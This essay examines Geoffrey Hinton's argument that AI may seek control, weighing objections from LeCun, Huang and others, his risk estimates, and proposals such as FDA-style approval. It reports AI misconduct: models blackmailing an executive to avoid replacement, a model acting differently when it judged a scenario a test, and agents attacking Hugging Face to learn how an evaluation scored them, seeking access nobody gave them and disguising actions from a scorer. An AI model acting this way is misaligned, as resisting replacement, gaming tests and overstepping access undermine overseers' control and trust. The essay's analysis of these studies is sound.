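Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, thinks Hinton's fear confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. In a social media post reported by The Decoder, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that even among people the smartest are not the ones in charge. He wrote that the urge to dominate comes from living in a social hierarchy, and that chimpanzees and wolves have it while orangutans, which are clever but not social, do not.

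LeCun expects people to stay in charge even of AI systems that are better than scientists at research. "We will still be their boss," he says in the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), comparing the relationship to that between a professor and a doctoral student. A professor can direct a student who is cleverer than she is, but she can usually follow his work once he explains it, and his career depends on her good opinion. LeCun himself notes that a doctoral student, unlike an AI system, is supposed to become independent in the end.

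Hinton's reply is already in the third step of his argument, where the system needs no built-in drive because it seeks control as a means to the goals people give it. The orangutan example therefore doesn't refute his argument. An orangutan with no urge to dominate will still push aside a branch to reach fruit.

To defend his position, LeCun would need to show that AI agents working on long, difficult tasks don't interfere with human controls, even when interfering would help them and nobody seems to be watching. This would have to remain true as the agents become more capable. Hinton would need to show that real systems, not just ideal planners, seek control while pursuing many ordinary goals, without a researcher steering them towards it. He would also need evidence that training cannot remove the tendency.

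### What models do when someone threatens to replace them

Lynch and colleagues tested part of this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study from Anthropic. They gave 16 leading models the job of handling email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model had a harmless business goal, and the emails revealed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. Nobody asked the model to protect itself. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail nearly disappeared.

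The models had therefore adopted a subgoal that nobody requested, in response to a threat. But the researchers had deliberately left them few other options, so the percentages do not show how often models would do this in ordinary work. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive far more often in runs where it stated that the situation was real (55%) than in runs where it stated that the situation was a test (6.5%).

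A related result in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model, complicates Hinton's explanation. In an earlier version of the scenario, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails indicated that its replacement would be more capable and share its values. If survival were only a means to its goals, the model should not have resisted replacement by a successor that would pursue them better. Bengio's second cause fits this result better, since models are trained on many stories about machines that resist being switched off. This explanation also poses a problem for LeCun, because it suggests that a system can pick up something like a survival drive from the writing of humans, who evolved one.

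### The attack on Hugging Face

A larger piece of evidence came from outside experiments on self-protection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scoring them.

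LeCun blames people for the incident. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in a badly designed enclosure. He is right that better containment could have prevented it, but nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. They were trying to succeed at a test by means they chose themselves, which is what Hinton's second step describes. The incident also supports part of the third step, because the agents sought access that nobody had given them because it seemed useful. METR adds that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, which shows that a system can know what people want without acting on it.

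The incident does not show that agents seek control in general. These agents were pursuing a specific goal, and many had an unusual reason to cheat because their tasks were impossible to complete honestly. METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything worse.

It also doesn't support the fourth step, about manipulating people. In the cases METR examined, agents that tried to disguise their actions did so to fool an automated scorer, whereas Ma reports Hinton as saying that the agents conspired to deceive human researchers.

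### People who misuse AI

Hinton also worries that people will deliberately misuse AI. Fortune (2023) reported his fear that bad actors could use it to divide society in the hope of gaining power, and at EmTech Digital he spoke of people who want to build robot soldiers. The subgoal argument concerns a different danger, an AI that goes beyond what anyone told it to do. A perfectly obedient AI would remove that danger but make misuse worse, because this kind of misuse requires an AI that does what its owner says.

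The EmTech host asked whether people would be safe in a world without bad actors. Hinton said he didn't know, but that they would be safer. He gave the Atlantic a firmer answer in September 2026, saying that someone like Vladimir Putin could give an AI terrible goals, but that an AI with a well-meaning owner might still derive subgoals that led it to get rid of people. The third step applies to bad actors too, since control is as useful for a terrible goal as for a good one. A dictator who gave a superintelligence a terrible goal could lose control of it like anyone else.

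## How likely Hinton thinks disaster is, and what he wants done

AI may be unlikely to take control even if control is useful for almost any goal. Hinton has estimated the danger several times since 2025, and his estimates differ in size and in the outcome they describe. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports the estimate he gave CBS that April. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, gives a figure for extinction. The headline of an El País interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, gives a much lower number. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports an answer without a number that Hinton gave Channel 4 News about four weeks later.

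| Reported | Outcome | Time span | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI takes control from people | None given | "More than 1%" and "less than 99%"; as a "wild guess", 10% to 20% | Nolan |
| June 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% | Lichtenberg |
| October 2026 | AI "will destroy us" | None given | 1% | Alpañés |
| November 2026 | AI exterminates humanity | None given | "A significant chance" | Kennedy |

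### Takeover and extinction

A takeover need not kill anyone, since even a benevolent superintelligence might take control. The risk of extinction by way of a takeover is therefore

P(takeover) × P(extinction if there is a takeover)

If the chance of a takeover is 15% and half of all takeovers would end in extinction, the chance of extinction by takeover is 7.5%. For extinction to be as likely as takeover, nearly every takeover would have to end in extinction, or people misusing AI would have to account for the rest of the risk. The takeover figure also has better support, because Nolan quotes Hinton giving it, while Lichtenberg states the extinction figure without quoting him. Other journalists have applied the range even more loosely. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Ezra Klein of the New York Times presented it to a guest in September 2026 as a risk of societal collapse.

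The 1% in El País is at most a tenth of the extinction figure Fortune had published in June. The reason for the difference is unclear.

In the same headline Hinton says "I'm not a doomer". He is right if a doomer is someone who expects catastrophe, since even at 20% he thinks people are four times as likely to avoid a takeover as to suffer one. The word also barely distinguishes him from people who build AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people use "doomer" more loosely to mean anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, and in that sense it fits all three men.

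### Huang's objection

Klein put the figure to a guest, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Huang said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Huang also called the 10% figure "not grounded on science".

Hinton largely concedes the point about science. Scribner notes that Hinton had told CNN a month earlier that such estimates were wild guesses, because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. But Huang himself told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Zero is a bolder claim than 10%, since it rules out every route to disaster, but limiting it to 2030 makes it less bold. In June 2025 Hinton guessed that superintelligence was 10 to 20 years away,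 so he too would put most of the danger after 2030.

In October Hinton replied to Huang through the Guardian. He said he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after being told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison conveys how large 10% is, but it doesn't answer Huang's question about where the 10% comes from. It also supports a stronger conclusion than Hinton needs, since the sensible response to such a bus is to stay off it, and he doesn't believe people will stop developing AI.

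### What a guess can justify

Hinton's figure expresses the strength of his belief. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody can get a probability by counting past accidents, as an insurer would, or calculate one from the failure rates of parts, as an engineer would. Two well-informed people could differ by a factor of ten without either making an arithmetic mistake. Axios observes that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would from an aircraft maker.

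A guess can still support a decision if the decision would be the same anywhere in the plausible range. Suppose that testing AI systems before release removed a tenth of the risk of extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected saving in lives would be

0.1 × p × 8 billion

where p is the risk. That comes to 80 million lives if p is 10% and 8 million if it is 1%. Governments impose expensive safety rules for far less, so the case for testing hardly depends on which of Hinton's numbers one prefers. Yoshua Bengio takes a similar view. He told Wiblin, a podcast host, that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him.

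A figure like this is too rough to show whether the danger grew last year, or whether a six-month pause would be worth more than a year of testing. The "tenth" in the example is as much a guess as p is. Almost any precaution also looks worthwhile if one multiplies a tiny invented probability by 8 billion lives, so the reason for thinking the risk isn't tiny has to come from somewhere other than the number. Hinton's reasons are the subgoal argument and the way AI agents already behave.

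### The radiologists

A forecaster's record is some evidence of how reliable his guesses are. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang cited Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Hinton had predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years.

They did not, and Hinton admits it. According to an AI-compiled profile that CEOInterviews publishes with its transcript of Khipu (2021), an online talk, he had not fully understood what radiologists do and had overlooked the elasticity of healthcare, meaning that people use more of it when it becomes easier to provide. Huang gives much the same explanation. 董's Chinese report of the Klein interview, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, says Huang told Klein that AI lets hospitals handle more cases and earn more, and that demand for radiologists has risen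 as a result.

For example, a hypothetical hospital has ten radiologists who can each read 100 scans a day, or 1,000 in total. If AI doubles their speed and the number of scans stays the same, the hospital needs only five radiologists. If quicker results lead doctors to order 2,400 scans a day, it needs twelve.

The mistake somewhat weakens Hinton's larger argument. He predicted what would happen in the world from what AI could do, without accounting for how hospitals and patients would respond. He makes a similar jump when he forecasts a takeover. An important difference is that hospitals and patients had a say in what happened to radiologists, and the danger in a takeover is that people would lose that influence.

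Huang's "all" is wrong. In 2023 Hinton worried that AI systems would soon form subgoals of their own, and they now do so routinely. He told the Guardian that a few years ago people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue agents learning to communicate with each other, "and it's all happened." He has also underestimated the speed of AI progress, the opposite of his error about radiologists. For most of his career he expected machines smarter than people to take many decades, and he told CBS in 2025 that AI had developed faster than he had expected. His record suggests that he is better at predicting what AI systems will do than how society will respond, and that he is unreliable about dates.

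### What he wants done

At the EmTech Digital conference in May 2023, Hinton said he wished he had a simple solution to push. Brown reports that he thought halting development might be rational but that expecting it was naive, because Google had to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China, and because AI was too useful in fields such as medicine. His one hope was that rivals should be able to cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, since it would be bad for everyone. But a shared danger does not guarantee cooperation, because a company that races ahead keeps most of the profit and bears only a small part of the risk.

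On 30 May 2023 Hinton signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The statement named no policy, which helps explain how people who disagreed about policy could all sign it.

Hinton made his first distinctive proposal in August 2025, when he said that companies should give AI "maternal instincts". Lichtenberg describes this as building models that want to care for people and protect them rather than gain power over them. The idea builds on a baby's control over its mother, an exception to Hinton's comparison with nature.

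He has said less about how to build such a system. At a conference in New York in May 2026, he recommended trying many different approaches and choosing training data with care, since nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. He also complained that hardly anyone was working on the problem, because companies were competing to build the smartest system rather than the kindest. Evolution produced maternal care over a very long time, and nobody knows whether training can produce anything as dependable. Even if it can, the proposal offers people safety more than control, because the AI, like a mother, would still make the decisions.

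Lichtenberg quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objects that researchers are not creating beings at all, only "interactive fiction" that predicts how real beings talk. Lichtenberg concludes that if Marcus is right, much of the urgency disappears. That doesn't follow, because a system with no inner life could still pursue a goal in ways that harm people, and training it to protect them would still be worthwhile.

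By autumn 2026 Hinton was asking for regulation. On 16 September he addressed a closed briefing for US senators, and afterwards he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act. He then told the Atlantic that the senators had been impressed by the comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States. By then the leading AI companies had backed calls to slow down. According to Ma, Hinton thought this was better than nothing but not good enough, and wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models.

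He developed the comparison in a podcast on 6 October, which led Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, to describe his idea as an approval system for AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that a company cannot simply invent a drug and start selling it. It has to convince the FDA, which takes around a billion dollars' worth of work, and he said AI companies should face at least such a requirement. The main effect would be to shift the burden of proof from outsiders, who now have to show that a released model is dangerous, to the developer, who would have to show before release that it was safe.

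The comparison has weak points. Unlike a drug, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested, as the blackmail experiment suggested. A billion-dollar requirement would also suit the largest companies and shut out small ones. And approval before release comes too late for some dangers, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation.

In an open letter of 13 October that addresses that last gap, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and keep a record of failures. This specific proposal comes closer to the cooperation Hinton had hoped for in 2023.

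Huang agrees with more of this than his attack on Hinton suggests. He told Klein that AI companies should not release products they can't control and should shut down if they can't contain their experiments. He also said outside auditors were a good idea. But he relies on engineering and the threat of legal liability, while Hinton wants companies to have to get permission first.

### Has he changed his mind about slowing down?

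Hinton told the Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that its purpose was not to stop people from developing things or getting rich. Two months later, Kennedy placed him firmly in the "slow it down, fast" camp.

That phrase is Kennedy's. She quotes Hinton asking whether it is better to join a safety-minded company such as Anthropic and hope that it gets there first, or to "just try and slow everything down anyway". She adds that he was unconvinced that American companies must press on in case China wins. In 2023 he had cited the same rivalry as a reason nobody would stop. The two views are compatible, since competition can explain why companies race without justifying the race.

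虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that in the October podcast Hinton still said AI would not stop, and that people should not refuse to use it because of the risk. Unlike in 2023, however, he now supports particular rules. A rule that lets a regulator refuse a product slows that product down, whatever Hinton prefers to call it, so he has moved towards slowing AI even though he still doesn't believe anyone can stop it.

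### Critics of his priorities

Some critics think Hinton worries about the wrong things. Marx (2024), in *Geoffrey Hinton’s misguided views on AI*, argues that Hinton's warnings distract from the harm AI already does to workers, the environment and marginalised people. Marx quotes Emily Bender, who said that people like Hinton would rather fight an imaginary villain than examine their own part in present harms. When CNN asked Hinton about such concerns in May 2023, he answered that they "weren't as existentially serious".

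That ranking makes sense only if the existential risk is real, which Marx denies. He calls it science fiction and thinks Hinton mistakes fluent text for understanding. The advances of the past two years have made that dismissal harder to defend, but the present harms would deserve attention either way. Hinton has also given them more attention since 2023. In 2025 he warned about mass surveillance and about the rich using AI to replace workers, and blamed the capitalist system for the latter. Sozai's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns*, a summary of a CNN interview, reports that he called for mandatory safety tests on chatbots, which would help people who use them now.

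In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly. But they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, and the radiologists are a good example of this. They also do not assume that AI which automates AI research will end in superintelligence. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience, its ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, the most neglected defence.

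Hinton has not answered them directly, but a remark he made to the Guardian in October applies to their emphasis on resilience. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he said. Resilience helps with a wave of cyberattacks or a sudden loss of jobs, because people can repair the damage and learn from it. It could also make a takeover harder, if hospitals, banks and power stations were better able to keep out an AI system trying to control them.
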